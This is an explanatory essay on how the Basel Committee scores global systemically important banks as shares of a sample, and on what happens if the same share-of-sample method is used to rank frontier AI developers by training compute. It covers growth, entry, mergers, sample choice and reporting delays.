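# Scoring AI developers by their share of a sample, as global banks are scored

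## How global banks are scored as shares of a sample

A global systemically important bank, or G-SIB, is a bank whose failure could damage the global financial system. Every November the Financial Stability Board (FSB), a body of central banks, finance ministries and supervisors from the largest economies, publishes a list of them. Banks on the list must fund themselves with more shareholders' capital than other banks do. The FSB bases the list mainly on a score. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for bank regulation, takes a sample of large banks, adds up their activity (lending, payments, derivatives and so on) and calculates each bank's share of each total. A bank with a large enough share goes on the list.

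A regulator might be able to rank frontier AI developers, the companies that train models at or near the most capable level of the day, in the same way. The obvious quantity to add up would be training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, so these models can spread in a way that the items on a bank's balance sheet don't.

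In an article of 30 September 2026, summarised in Mondaq's *FinTech Global FS Regulatory Round-up* (2026), Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, argued that policymakers must first establish what problem they are trying to solve, and that rigorous testing of models is a better starting point than a formal regulatory framework. A share of a sample scores a company rather than a model. It is fair to ask what problem a ranking of AI developers would solve, because the ranking of banks began with a definite one.

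### Why regulators rank banks

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments found that they could not let some banks fail, and rescued them with public money. A very large bank owes money to other banks, processes their payments and trades derivatives with them, so its collapse can bring down otherwise sound firms. But the expectation of rescue creates moral hazard, because creditors who count on a bailout lend to the bank at low interest rates and do little to check its risks.

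The G20 countries set up the Financial Stability Board (FSB) in 2009 in response to the financial crisis, according to Portfolio.hu's *Megjelent a világ legfontosabb bankjainak a névsora, mutatjuk a listát* (2026). In November 2011 the FSB published measures against systemic risk and moral hazard, and in the same publication it named the first group of global systemically important banks (G-SIBs). It chose them using a method developed by the Basel Committee, according to the FSB's *2025 list of global systemically important banks* (2025).

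A bank on the list must hold an extra capital buffer. It must also meet a standard for "total loss-absorbing capacity", under which it issues bonds and other instruments that the authorities can write down or turn into shares when the bank is close to failing, so that investors bear the loss before taxpayers do. Finally, it must have a plan for winding down or restructuring the whole group.

The score estimates how much damage a bank's failure would do, not how likely the failure is. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) No 1222/2014* (2014), which turns the Basel method into European rules, lets supervisors support their decisions with extra indicators, but not with indicators of the probability that the bank will fail. A safe large bank and a reckless one of the same size therefore get the same score. Anyone applying the method to AI would have to decide what counts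 as a failure. It might be the bankruptcy of a company that thousands of businesses depend on, or a model causing serious harm while its developer stays financially healthy. An indicator that fits one may be useless for the other.

### From indicators to a score

The score combines thirteen measured quantities, called indicators, in five categories that each make up a fifth of the result. For each indicator, the Basel Committee adds up the values of all the banks in the sample to get the denominator. The table gives the denominators for the end of 2024 from the Basel Committee's *Global systemically important banks (G-SIB)*, a page of data and explanations on the scoring. The weights follow from the averaging rules in the EU regulation.

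| Category | Indicator | Weight in final score | Sample total, end-2024 (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | Total exposures | 20% | 112,282 |
| Cross-border activity | Claims on other countries | 10% | 26,525 |
| | Liabilities to other countries | 10% | 21,778 |
| Interconnectedness | Assets within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,305 |
| | Liabilities within the financial system | 6.67% | 11,117 |
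| | Securities outstanding | 6.67% | 20,204 |
| Substitutability | Assets under custody | 6.67% | 227,864 |
| | Payments | 6.67% | 3,448,906 |
| | Underwriting of debt and shares | 3.33% | 9,105 |
| | Trading volume | 3.33% | 242,670 (fixed income); 250,876 (shares and other securities) |
| Complexity | Over-the-counter derivatives | 6.67% | 715,872 |
| | Level 3 assets | 6.67% | 756 |
| | Trading and available-for-sale securities | 6.67% | 4,445 |

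Total exposures include loans, securities, derivatives and promises to lend. Substitutability is how hard it would be for customers to find another provider. For example, a custody bank looks after securities for its clients, who cannot all move to a competitor overnight. Over-the-counter derivatives are contracts that two parties negotiate privately. The indicator counts their notional amount, the sum on which the payments depend, which is far larger than what either side owes. Level 3 assets are holdings without an observable market price, which a bank has to value with its own models.

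The calculation runs as follows.

1. Divide the bank's value for an indicator by the denominator and multiply by 10,000. The result is the bank's share in basis points (bp), a basis point being one hundredth of one percent. Across the whole sample, the shares of any one indicator add up to 10,000.
2. Average the shares within each category. The average is a simple one except in substitutability, where underwriting and trading volume count half as much as custody and payments.
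3. If the substitutability score comes out above 500 bp, replace it with 500.
4. Average the five category scores and round to the nearest whole basis point.

In one line:

score = (size + cross-border activity + interconnectedness + min(substitutability, 500) + complexity) ÷ 5

An imaginary bank with total exposures of €4,000 billion has a share of 4,000 ÷ 112,282, or 356 bp, of the end-2024 total. Size has only one indicator, so 356 is also the category score. The same bank might score 300 on cross-border activity, 280 on interconnectedness, 900 on substitutability and 340 on complexity. The cap cuts the 900 to 500, so the five scores add up to 1,776, and the final score is a fifth of that, 355. Without the cap, it would be 435. Because of the cap, substitutability can add at most 100 points to a final score, however dominant a bank is in custody or payments. That probably helps explain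 why Bank of New York Mellon and State Street, two custody specialists, are both in the lowest band of the list.

A bank with the same €4,000 billion of exposures would have scored 603 bp on size at the end of 2013, when the sample's total exposures were €66,313 billion. That total grew by 69% over the next eleven years, so a bank whose exposures stayed at €4,000 billion would have lost 247 points on size and about 49 points in its final score.

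Some denominators fall as well as rise. The sample's Level 3 assets fell from €595 billion at the end of 2013 to €387 billion at the end of 2017, then rose to €756 billion by the end of 2024. A bank that held €20 billion of them throughout would have scored 336 bp on that indicator for 2013, 517 bp for 2017 and 265 bp for 2024. Exchange rates also affect scores because the Committee adds everything up in euros, so when the dollar strengthens, American banks' shares of the total rise a little.

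Even a clerical correction to one bank's figures changes the sample totals and therefore, as the Basel Committee points out, the scores of all the other banks. The effect is small in a sample of this size. If another bank found that it had overstated its exposures by €1,000 billion, an enormous error, the €4,000 billion bank's size score would rise from 356 to 359 and its final score by less than one point. The effect would be larger in a sample of only a handful of AI developers, because each of them would make up a large part of every total.

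### The cut-off and the buckets

A bank with a score of at least 130 bp is a G-SIB. The Basel Committee groups these banks by score into buckets 100 bp wide, each with its own requirement for extra capital, set as a percentage of risk-weighted assets (the bank's assets, with riskier ones counted more heavily). The bank must meet the requirement with common equity tier 1 (CET1), which is essentially shareholders' equity. The scores and percentages below are the Committee's, and the names come from the 2026 list as Portfolio.hu reproduced it.

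| Bucket | Score (bp) | Extra CET1 capital | Banks on the 2026 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 530–629 | 3.5% | none |
| 4 | 430–529 | 2.5% | JPMorgan Chase |
| 3 | 330–429 | 2.0% | Bank of America, BNP Paribas, Citigroup, HSBC, Industrial and Commercial Bank of China |
| 2 | 230–329 | 1.5% | Agricultural Bank of China, Bank of China, Barclays, China Construction Bank, Goldman Sachs, Crédit Agricole, UBS |
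| 1 | 130–229 | 1.0% | Bank of Communications, Bank of New York Mellon, Deutsche Bank, BPCE, ING, Mizuho, Morgan Stanley, MUFG, Royal Bank of Canada, Santander, Société Générale, Standard Chartered, State Street, Sumitomo Mitsui, Toronto Dominion, Wells Fargo |

The imaginary bank with 355 points falls in bucket 3 and must hold extra equity equal to 2% of its risk-weighted assets. Without the cap, it would have scored 435 and been in bucket 4 with JPMorgan. Each higher bucket adds half a percentage point to the requirement, except the top one, which adds a full point. The last step is larger to discourage banks from growing into the top bucket, which regulators want to keep empty, as Portfolio.hu explains. For a bank with €800 billion of risk-weighted assets, half a percentage point is €4 billion of equity.

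The Committee fixed the cut-off and the bucket boundaries at end-2012 but recalculates the denominators every year, so the cut-off of 130 basis points represents a growing amount of banking activity. On size alone, 130 basis points of the sample was about €862 billion of exposures at the end of 2013 and about €1,460 billion at the end of 2024.

The cut-off of 130 also makes sense only for a sample of about 75 banks. If 75 banks were all equal, each would score 133, so the cut-off is close to the average score. Five equal AI developers would each score 2,000, more than three times the upper end of the top bucket. A regulator that used the formula for AI would therefore have to decide how many developers to include in the total, and then set its own cut-off.

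Supervisors may designate a bank even if it scores below 130, or put a bank in a higher bucket than its score indicates. In the EU, they must then give the European Banking Authority (EBA) their reasons in writing. The EU also calculates a second score for its own banks, which treats the countries that share its system for dealing with failing banks as a single home market. A supervisor may use that score to move a bank down by at most one bucket. In the United States, the Federal Reserve sets the surcharges, partly with a score that divides by fixed totals from a past date. Walker (2026), in *US-Basel G-Sib surcharge gap widens to biggest on record*, counted six American banks with higher surcharges at home than under the Basel rules.

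### Which banks count in the total

Because every score is a fraction of the sample, the rules for entering the sample matter as much as the formula. Under the European Commission's regulation, the sample includes the 75 largest banks in the world by total exposures and any bank that was a G-SIB the year before, even if it is no longer among the largest 75. The EBA can also add or remove banks where this is necessary for an adequate picture of global finance, taking into account the sample that the Basel Committee uses. The membership changes a little from year to year.

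Ranking by exposures is mechanical and leaves little to argue about, but exposures are only one of thirteen indicators, and a bank with a fairly small balance sheet can matter a great deal for payments or custody. Last year's G-SIBs stay in the sample automatically so that a bank cannot avoid scoring by falling to seventy-sixth place. The EBA can use its discretion to add banks that the ranking misses.

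Banks outside the main sample whose exposures exceed €200 billion form an "additional sample". They report the same data, but the Basel Committee neither scores them nor adds their figures to the denominators. At the end of 2024 this group included KBC of Belgium, American Express and the American broker Charles Schwab. If KBC grew by a tenth but stayed outside the main sample, no other bank's score would change.

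The published denominators are totals for the main sample, so they exclude many banks that supervisors still monitor. Reporting costs these banks money, and fewer of them may soon have to do it. A proposed threshold of €350 billion would cut their number by 60%, or 24 banks, according to Walker (2026), in *Basel G-Sib rule change could spare 24 banks reporting*. Scores would stay the same because these banks aren't in the denominators. An AI regulator could likewise collect data on smaller developers before deciding whether to include them in the denominator.

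### The yearly round

The November 2026 list is based on the banks' accounts for 31 December 2025. National authorities check what the banks submit, and the Committee reviews the data from June to August and computes the scores in August. In Europe, the EBA tells supervisors by 31 July which banks are in the sample, and they have until 1 September to calculate the scores of their own banks. In the autumn, the Committee approves the results and passes them to the FSB. In the previous round, it did so at a meeting on 2 October (Basel Committee, 2025), and the FSB published its list in November.

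Because the scoring uses a single date, a bank can lower its score by shrinking for a few days around New Year. On 16 October 2026 the Basel Committee (2026) published final amendments against this "window dressing", along with a consultation on the whole scoring method.

The Committee publishes enough data with the list for outsiders to recalculate the scores. For the 2025 round, the Basel Committee (2025) released the denominators, the indicator values of each bank in the sample, the cut-off score and the bucket thresholds. A bank that disagrees with its position can trace it to particular figures, and so can its competitors. AI developers publish nothing comparable about their training runs, so a regulator would have to obtain the numbers and then persuade the companies to let it publish them.

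The FSB published the 2026 list on 25 November. It has 29 banks, and its membership has not changed since 2023, when Bank of Communications joined and Credit Suisse and UniCredit left (Gandel, 2026). Only two banks changed buckets in 2026. BNP Paribas moved from bucket 2 to bucket 3, which raises its buffer from 1.5% to 2%, and the Japanese group MUFG moved from bucket 2 to bucket 1, which lowers its buffer from 1.5% to 1%. In 2025, Bank of America and Industrial and Commercial Bank of China moved to higher buckets and Deutsche Bank moved to a lower one. The Financial Stability Board (2025) attributed those moves largely to changes in the complexity of the banks' activities, and it gave much the same explanation in 2026.

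Despite this apparent stability, the shares do shift. Mok (2026), in *China overtakes US in aggregate bank systemic scores*, reported that the combined score of the Chinese banks had passed that of the American banks for the first time, as the American scores fell in size and substitutability. The American banks could have grown in both categories and still lost share if the rest of the sample grew faster.

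Boursorama's *BNP Paribas maintenu sur la liste G-SIB de l'ACPR* (2026) reports that the French supervisor's notice to BNP Paribas refers to data from 31 December 2025. The bank has until 1 January 2028 to meet the higher capital requirement, two years after the date of the balance sheet that the Committee measured. But a bank that drops to a lower bucket can normally use the smaller buffer at once, according to Portfolio.hu, though its national authority may make it wait. Under the EU's rules, the lower figure applies from the following 1 January.

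A two-year delay is tolerable for a bank. The bank needs time to raise equity or retain profits, and its share of the sample rarely changes much in the meantime because the total moves slowly. The sample's exposures grew by 7.7% in 2024. An AI developer, by contrast, can train, sell and retire several generations of models in two years.

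## What growth, entry and merger do to a share

Imagine a regulator who scores five AI developers on one indicator, the compute that each of them used for training over the past year. Developer A used 40 units, B 30, C 15, D 10 and E 5. It doesn't matter how many FLOP make up a unit, because the units cancel out. If a developer used x units and the whole sample used X, the developer's score in basis points is

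s = 10,000 × x ÷ X

X is 100 here, so A scores 4,000, B 3,000, C 1,500, D 1,000 and E 500. Each bank indicator is also a fraction of this form, and growth, entry and merger affect it in the same way.

A developer's score can rise or fall in a year when it did nothing unusual, because the numerator x depends only on that developer but the denominator X includes everyone's compute. The table shows the scores after each of four changes, applied separately to the original 100 units.

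| Developer | Units at the start | Score at the start | All grow tenfold | F enters with 25 units | A grows tenfold, the rest fivefold | B and C merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 3,200 | 5,714 | 4,000 |
| B | 30 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 2,400 | 2,143 | 4,500 (B and C together) |
| C | 15 | 1,500 | 1,500 | 1,200 | 1,071 | – |
| D | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 | 714 | 1,000 |
| E | 5 | 500 | 500 | 400 | 357 | 500 |
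| F | – | – | – | 2,000 | – | – |
| Total units | 100 | | 1,000 | 125 | 700 | 100 |

Suppose also that the regulator designates every developer with a score of at least 1,000. This cut-off, like the developers, is hypothetical. At the start, A, B, C and D meet it.

### Growth

If all five developers grow tenfold, the total grows tenfold too and no score changes. E now uses 50 units, more than A did a year earlier, and still scores 500. A regulator who saw only the scores would not know that any developer had grown.

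This makes some sense for banks. When all banks grow along with the economy, a failing bank's customers can turn to rivals that have also grown, so the failure of a bank with a given share may do about the same relative damage as before. The argument is weaker for AI. If 50 units are enough to train a model that can help someone build a weapon, then E can now train one, and A's 400 units don't change that. A regulator who wants to catch this kind of growth needs a measure that doesn't grow with the industry.

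Unequal growth does change the scores. After any round of growth,

new score = old score × (the developer's growth ÷ the total's growth)

The growth factor of the total is the average of the developers' growth factors, weighted by their old shares. If A's compute grows tenfold and everyone else's grows fivefold, the total grows by a factor of 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 5 = 7. A's score is multiplied by 10/7 and rises to 5,714. Every other developer's score is multiplied by 5/7, a fall of 29%. D's compute grows fivefold in that year, but its score falls from 1,000 to 714 and it drops off the regulator's list.

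If the same growth rates continue, A's score rises to 7,273 in the second year and 8,421 in the third. Its yearly gains get smaller because A makes up more and more of the total it is measured against, even though the ratio of A's compute to everyone else's doubles each year. After three years, E has 625 units, more than fifteen times what A had at the start, and scores 132, two points above the cut-off for banks.

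A large developer's weight in the total also dampens changes in its score from year to year. If A grows by 10% and nobody else grows, its score rises by 5.8%, to 4,231, and the other four developers' scores each fall by 3.8%. If a bank with a score of 355 grew by 10% on every indicator and the other banks didn't grow, its score would rise by 9.6% and theirs would fall by about a third of one percent. (This ignores the cap on substitutability.) A bank can therefore more or less treat the total as fixed, but A's decisions noticeably change every developer's score.

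Real developers are currently growing at different rates. OpenAI and Anthropic are adding compute faster than the world as a whole, according to Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI development. That comparison covers all their compute, not only training, but it suggests something like the case in which A outgrows the rest. Epoch adds that the two companies may hold a much larger part of the world's compute within a few years, and that their growth would then depend more directly on how many chips the industry can produce. Their shares would then level off, even if their compute kept growing.

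### Entry and exit

When F enters with 25 units, the total rises to 125. Each of the five incumbents keeps 100/125 of its old score, so A falls to 3,200 and E to 400, although none of them has shrunk. An entrant always reduces incumbents' scores by a percentage equal to its own share, here 20%. D falls to 800 and leaves the list because F entered.

Entry hardly changes scores in the bank sample because a new member normally comes in near the bottom. A bank with €500 billion of exposures would have had 44 bp of the total at the end of 2024, so its entry would have lowered the other banks' size scores by less than 0.5%. AI developers can come in much nearer the top. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, name xAI, Inflection and Mistral as relative newcomers that joined OpenAI and Google DeepMind in training frontier models.

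Exit works the same way in reverse. If E went bankrupt and nobody took over its work, the other four scores would rise by about 5%. If the same happened to A, the other four scores would rise by two thirds.

A developer can even seem to leave just because a training run finishes late. A bank has exposures on its balance sheet all year, but a large training run finishes only once. If the regulator counts each run in the year it finishes, and A's run finishes on 5 January instead of 20 December, A's compute for the old year is zero. B then scores 5,000, C 2,500, D 1,667 and E 833. The regulator could reduce this effect by averaging over several years, but the industry grows so quickly that the latest year would still dominate the average.

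### Merger

If B and C merge, the new company has 45 units and a score of 4,500. The total stays at 100, so nobody else's score changes, but A is no longer the largest developer. The merged company might be able to train a 45-unit model, which neither B nor C could have trained alone, and the higher score would reflect that.

The merged company's score is the sum of the two old scores because both have the same denominator. For the same reason, Mok could compare China and the United States by adding up their banks' scores. When banks merge, however, the sum isn't exact. Two custody banks that each reach the cap of 500 on substitutability would score 500 together after merging, and anything they had owed each other would no longer count toward interconnectedness.

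A merger between two firms outside the sample can amount to an entry. There is an example in the Basel Committee's published lists of sample members. The American banks BB&T and SunTrust were both outside the main sample at the end of 2018. They merged in 2019 as Truist, which was in the main sample by the end of that year, so all its exposures counted in the total for the first time. The lists also reflect a merger between two sample members. UBS took over Credit Suisse in 2023, and the main sample went from two Swiss banks to one.

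The result for B and C also depends on what the regulator measures. The 40, 30, 15, 10 and 5 units are each developer's training compute for the whole year. A regulator more worried about single models might count only each developer's largest run. If each of the five put all its compute into one run, the starting scores would be the same. After the merger, however, the new company's largest run would still be B's 30 units until it trained something bigger, and C's 15 units would drop out of the total, leaving 85. The merged company would score 3,529, and A would rise to 4,706 and stay in first place.

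### A cut-off for five firms

The scores in a sample add up to 10,000 (slightly less for banks, because of the cap), which limits how many firms can reach a given score. At most 76 firms can score 130 or more before rounding, because 77 firms with 130 points each would total 10,010.

All five developers would score above the bank cut-off of 130. E would be in the same bucket as JPMorgan, and the other four would score too high for any bucket. To stay below the cut-off, a developer would have to use less than about a thirtieth of A's compute.

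Real AI shares are similar in size to the invented ones. Kumar and Manning used a database of notable models to work out how much of each year's training compute went into the largest single model. GPT-3 took 46% of the 2020 total and Google's Minerva 15% of the 2022 total. By their figures, Gemini Ultra took about 37% in 2023. In basis points, these models would have scored about 4,600, 1,500 and 3,700. The database leaves out many small models, so the true shares were probably a little lower, but still far above 130 basis points. A developer that trained several models in a year would have had a larger share than its largest model alone.

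The regulator could set its own cut-off by keeping the ratio of the bank cut-off to the average bank score. Five developers average 2,000, so their cut-off would be about 1,950, which A and B would exceed. The average depends on how many firms are in the sample, however small they are. If five start-ups with a tenth of a unit each joined, the total would rise only from 100 to 100.5, but the average would halve and the cut-off would drop to 975. C and D, with scores of 1,493 and 995, would then be designated too.

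The other option is a fixed number, such as the 1,000 in the running example. Tiny newcomers barely affect it, but it limits how many developers the regulator can designate, since no more than ten can score 1,000 or more. Twenty equally large developers would each score 500, so none would be on the list, even if every one had more compute than A has today.

Kumar and Manning use the same arithmetic to describe how concentrated the industry is. If the largest run takes half of the year's training compute, at most two developers can train at that scale, and if it takes 5%, up to twenty can. They expect the number of developers at the largest scale to grow. If they are right, a fixed cut-off would catch fewer and fewer of these developers, and the regulator would have to keep lowering it.

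### How fast the totals grow

The total exposures of the bank sample grew by about 4.9% a year from the end of 2013 to the end of 2024. At that rate, they would take about 48 years to grow tenfold. Assets under custody grew fastest of the totals that the Basel Committee has published for the whole period, at about 7.8% a year, and would still take three decades to grow tenfold. Total exposures rose most in 2021, by 15.7%.

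Frontier training compute grows by the same proportion in about four months as the bank sample's exposures did in those eleven years. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown by a factor of 5 a year since 2020 (90% confidence interval 4 to 6), doubling every 5.2 months. For AI models of all kinds, it finds growth by a factor of 4.4 a year since 2010. Compute grows tenfold in about 17 months at a factor of 5 a year, and in about 20 months at a factor of 4.

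These rates describe the largest models, but the denominator of a share is the total for the whole sample. Kumar and Manning found that the total training compute of notable models grew even faster between 2017 and 2023, by a factor of 6.3 a year. They expect slower growth in the years ahead, by a factor of 4.1 a year for all AI computing. That figure is a weighted average of the historical rate and another researcher's forecast of 3.4, with the forecast given three times as much weight. They describe the weighting as subjective.

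Growth in training compute may slow for two reasons. First, training can't outgrow the supply of chips forever, and Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5 times a year, down from roughly 6 times in 2023. Second, Epoch attributes about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018 to longer training runs, and estimates that runs will reach the longest duration that makes economic sense, about nine months, around 2027. But even if training compute grew no faster than chip sales, it would grow about tenfold in two and a half years, so the comparison with banks doesn't depend much on which forecast is right.

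The total is much harder to estimate. Epoch AI's table of models, published with its capabilities data, has no compute figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, all closed models from 2026. It does have one for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model from the same year, at about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The largest run that Epoch knows of is Grok 4, which xAI released in July 2025, at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the largest runs had kept growing fivefold a year since then, somebody would have trained a model with about eight times as much compute by November 2026. Somebody quite possibly has, but the public data can't confirm it.

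A wrong figure for one developer also distorts the scores of the others, far more than it would among banks. Epoch's table has estimates for five models that five different developers released in 2025:

| Model | Developer | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Score | Score if Grok 4 used half as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | xAI | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 8,088 | 6,790 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 1,068 | 1,793 |
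| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 534 | 896 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 243 | 407 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 68 | 114 |

The scores here are simple arithmetic on one model per developer, so they are only an illustration. Epoch marks the figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max as "Speculative". If Grok 4 used half as much compute as Epoch estimates, the scores of the other four models would rise by 68%, even though their own compute figures stayed the same. A regulator would need reliable figures from all the large developers before it could trust any of their scores.

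### Before a score takes effect

For banks, a higher requirement takes effect two years after the date of the accounts used to set it. If frontier training compute grows 5-fold a year, it grows 25-fold in those two years, or between 16-fold and 36-fold across Epoch's confidence interval.

A delay makes a share out of date only if members of the sample grow at different rates, because equal growth cancels out. If a bank with a score of 200 grows by 15% a year while the rest of the sample grows by 5%, its true score after two years is about 240, and the old score places it one bucket too low. In the case where A grows tenfold each year and the rest fivefold, after two years the regulator would still be using a score of 4,000 for A, whose true score would be 7,273, and 500 for E, whose true score would be 227.

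The effect is greatest for a new developer. Suppose A to E each grow fivefold a year, and F, which appears in year 1 with 25 units, grows tenfold a year. The regulator keeps to the bank timetable and its cut-off of 1,000.

| End of year | A's units | F's units | F's score on that date | F's score in force from the next day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 25 | 476 | none |
| 2 | 1,000 | 250 | 909 | none |
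| 3 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 1,667 | 476 |
| 4 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 2,857 | 909 |
| 5 | 125,000 | 250,000 | 4,444 | 1,667 |

By the time F's first score takes effect, F has a hundred times as much compute as the regulator measured, and the score is too low for designation. F crosses the cut-off during year 3, but its first requirement applies only after the end of year 5. By then F has twice as much compute as A.

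Few companies could outgrow the whole industry by a factor of two for four years in a row, so this is close to a worst case. But xAI, founded in 2023, did something comparable over a shorter period. On the bank timetable, a score based on data from 31 December 2023 would have taken effect on 1 January 2026, almost six months after xAI released Grok 4, the model with the largest known training run.

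Developers can also build a great deal in two years. A one-gigawatt data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch, so a company that broke ground on the day of the measurement would be close to finishing when the requirement took effect. Epoch expects Meta's Hyperion site to have the computing capacity of 3.7 million Nvidia H100 chips by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest AI data centre known today. Banks must meet the requirements from the 2026 list that same month. A list of AI developers on the same timetable would use data from the end of 2025, so it would leave out any training that Meta had done at Hyperion.

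A regulator of AI developers could move faster than this timetable. Unlike a capital requirement, a duty to test models or report incidents could apply within weeks. The regulator could also collect compute figures every quarter instead of once a year. It would still need comparable data from every developer in the sample before it could score any of them, so the slowest developer to report would delay all the scores.

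### How often the lead changes

A regulator might prefer to score developers by what their models can do instead of by their share of compute, and the ranking would then change more often. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines each model's results on many tests into a single number. OpenAI's GPT-4 led this index for about a year after its release in March 2023. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, and between then and June 2026 the lead changed 17 times, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. The longest after GPT-4's was that of OpenAI's o1, at just over three months. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro overtook o1 at the end of March 2025 and led for 16 days, based on the release dates Epoch AI lists.

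At that pace, the leading model would change about fifteen times between the date of a measurement and the date of the requirement. In some of these changes, a company overtakes itself, as when OpenAI's o1 replaced its o1-mini. Globaia, a website with a dashboard of Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one laboratory to another since GPT-4, or roughly one every three months. This count is more relevant to a regulator of companies, and at that rate there would still be eight or nine separate turns in the lead over two years.

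The lead is often narrow, so a change of leader may not mean much. In Epoch's table, GPT-5.5 Pro scores 161.3 and Claude Fable 5 scores 161.0, with a margin of error of several points either way. The whole field also improves quickly. GPT-5.2 Pro, which OpenAI released on 11 December 2025, scores 154.7. By the end of May 2026, before the Basel Committee's yearly review of the bank data was due to start, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had released at least ten models with higher scores.

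Shares of compute would probably be steadier than this, since a company can't build data centres as often as it releases models. But the developer with the most compute may not have the best model. GPT-5 scores higher on Epoch's index than Grok 4, which came out a month earlier, even though OpenAI used about an eighth as much compute to train GPT-5, by Epoch's rough estimates.

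## Who belongs in a sample of AI developers

Only firms in the sample get a score, and the sample's total is the denominator of every score. If the regulator leaves out developer A, perhaps because A is a foreign company that refuses to report, A has no score and the other four scores rise by two thirds, as they would if A had closed down.

A regulator may want to score fewer firms than it counts in the denominator. A score brings paperwork and perhaps legal duties, so there is a case for scoring only a few firms. The denominator should include every firm with a lot of compute, though a rough estimate will do for firms the regulator doesn't intend to score. The Basel Committee can use one sample for both purposes because any bank it leaves out is small compared with the total.

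### How the bank sample drifts

The bank sample follows a ranking by size, so its membership can change even when the rule stays the same. The Basel Committee's published lists contain 15 Chinese banks for the end of 2020 and 19 for the end of 2024. Bank of Jiangsu and Bank of Shanghai joined at the end of 2021, China Zheshang Bank at the end of 2023 and Bank of Ningbo at the end of 2024. These banks moved up the ranking, so adding them took no policy decision. China now has the largest national group in the sample, well ahead of the United States with 12 banks.

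Some banks go back and forth. Bank of Jiangsu and Bank of Shanghai had already been in the sample at the end of 2014 and then dropped out for several years. The Japanese broker Nomura was in the main sample at the end of 2021, out a year later, in again at the end of 2023 and out at the end of 2024. (For 2023 the tables also list it in the additional sample, so its position that year isn't clear.)

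This hardly affects banks' scores, because the banks that enter or leave the sample rank near the bottom. F's entry, by contrast, lowered every other developer's score by a fifth.

### How much compute the largest developers use

Testing membership rules on real companies requires rough estimates of each company's compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) provides some of the best public estimates, covering the chips available to five developers at the end of 2025. Epoch converts chip counts into H100-equivalents (H100e) by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each type of chip and Nvidia's H100 can perform.

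The figures cover research, training and inference (running finished models for users), so they include more than the training compute in the running example. OpenAI used about half of its compute for inference in 2025.

The table shows the estimates converted to scores in basis points. The narrow sample consists of the five developers, and the wide sample includes all AI chips running worldwide.

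| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Score, narrow sample | Score, world total of 16 million | Score, world total of 12 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2,845 | 1,089 | 1,453 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2,584 | 989 | 1,319 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1,942 | 744 | 992 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1,626 | 623 | 830 |
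| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | 1,004 | 384 | 513 |

There are two world totals because nobody knows how many of the chips sold by the end of 2025 were already running. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that chips sold by then totaled about 20 million H100e. About 16 million of that was running if chips take one quarter to get from the seller into service, or about 12 million if they take two.

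OpenAI's score is 2.0 to 2.6 times as high in the narrow sample as in the wide one, depending on the world total. With the running example's cut-off of 1,000, the regulator would designate all five developers in the narrow sample, though SpaceXAI would exceed the cut-off by only four points. In the wide sample, the regulator would designate only OpenAI if the world total were 16 million. If it were 12 million, the regulator would designate OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and Anthropic would fall eight points short.

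The wide total is best treated as an upper limit on the denominator rather than as a sample of AI developers. It includes chips used to recommend videos and advertisements, chips used to run models for biology, and chips on which other companies run open-weight models.

The estimates are also quite uncertain. If the other four medians are right, OpenAI's score in the narrow sample could range from 2,220 to 3,326 across the 90% interval for its own figure. If OpenAI's median is right, it scores 2,088 with the other four all at the top of their intervals and 3,669 with them all at the bottom, though four estimates are unlikely to be that wrong in the same direction. In the wide sample, OpenAI's score ranges from 782 to 1,821 across its interval and the two world totals.

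OpenAI's figure is one of the better ones. The company disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025, and Epoch worked out how many chips that would power. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) includes a second estimate of 1.64 million, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud computing. The same document gives SpaceXAI 635,000 H100e instead of the 615,000 in the launch article, which would raise SpaceXAI's score from 1,004 to 1,033.

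The order may have changed since the end of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic's spending on compute is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

### Choosing by rank or by a floor

The closest copy of the bank rule would take the N developers with the most compute. With N = 5, the sample would be the five in the table, which Epoch AI believes had the most compute of any developers in 2025 and 2026 (*Our estimates of how much computing power is used*, 2026).

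Any particular sample size N is difficult to justify. The seventy-fifth and seventy-sixth largest banks are probably much alike, so it matters little where the Basel Committee cuts off its sample. Epoch's ranking of AI developers covers only the top five. A sample of ten might include Microsoft and Amazon, which train large models of their own, and a few Chinese companies, but their order is unknown.

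With a fixed N, a newcomer also pushes out another developer. If the regulator always takes five and F enters with 25 units, E drops out even though its compute hasn't changed. The total becomes 120 and A scores 3,333, compared with 3,200 if E had stayed in. The distortion is small, but the regulator also stops receiving data from E.

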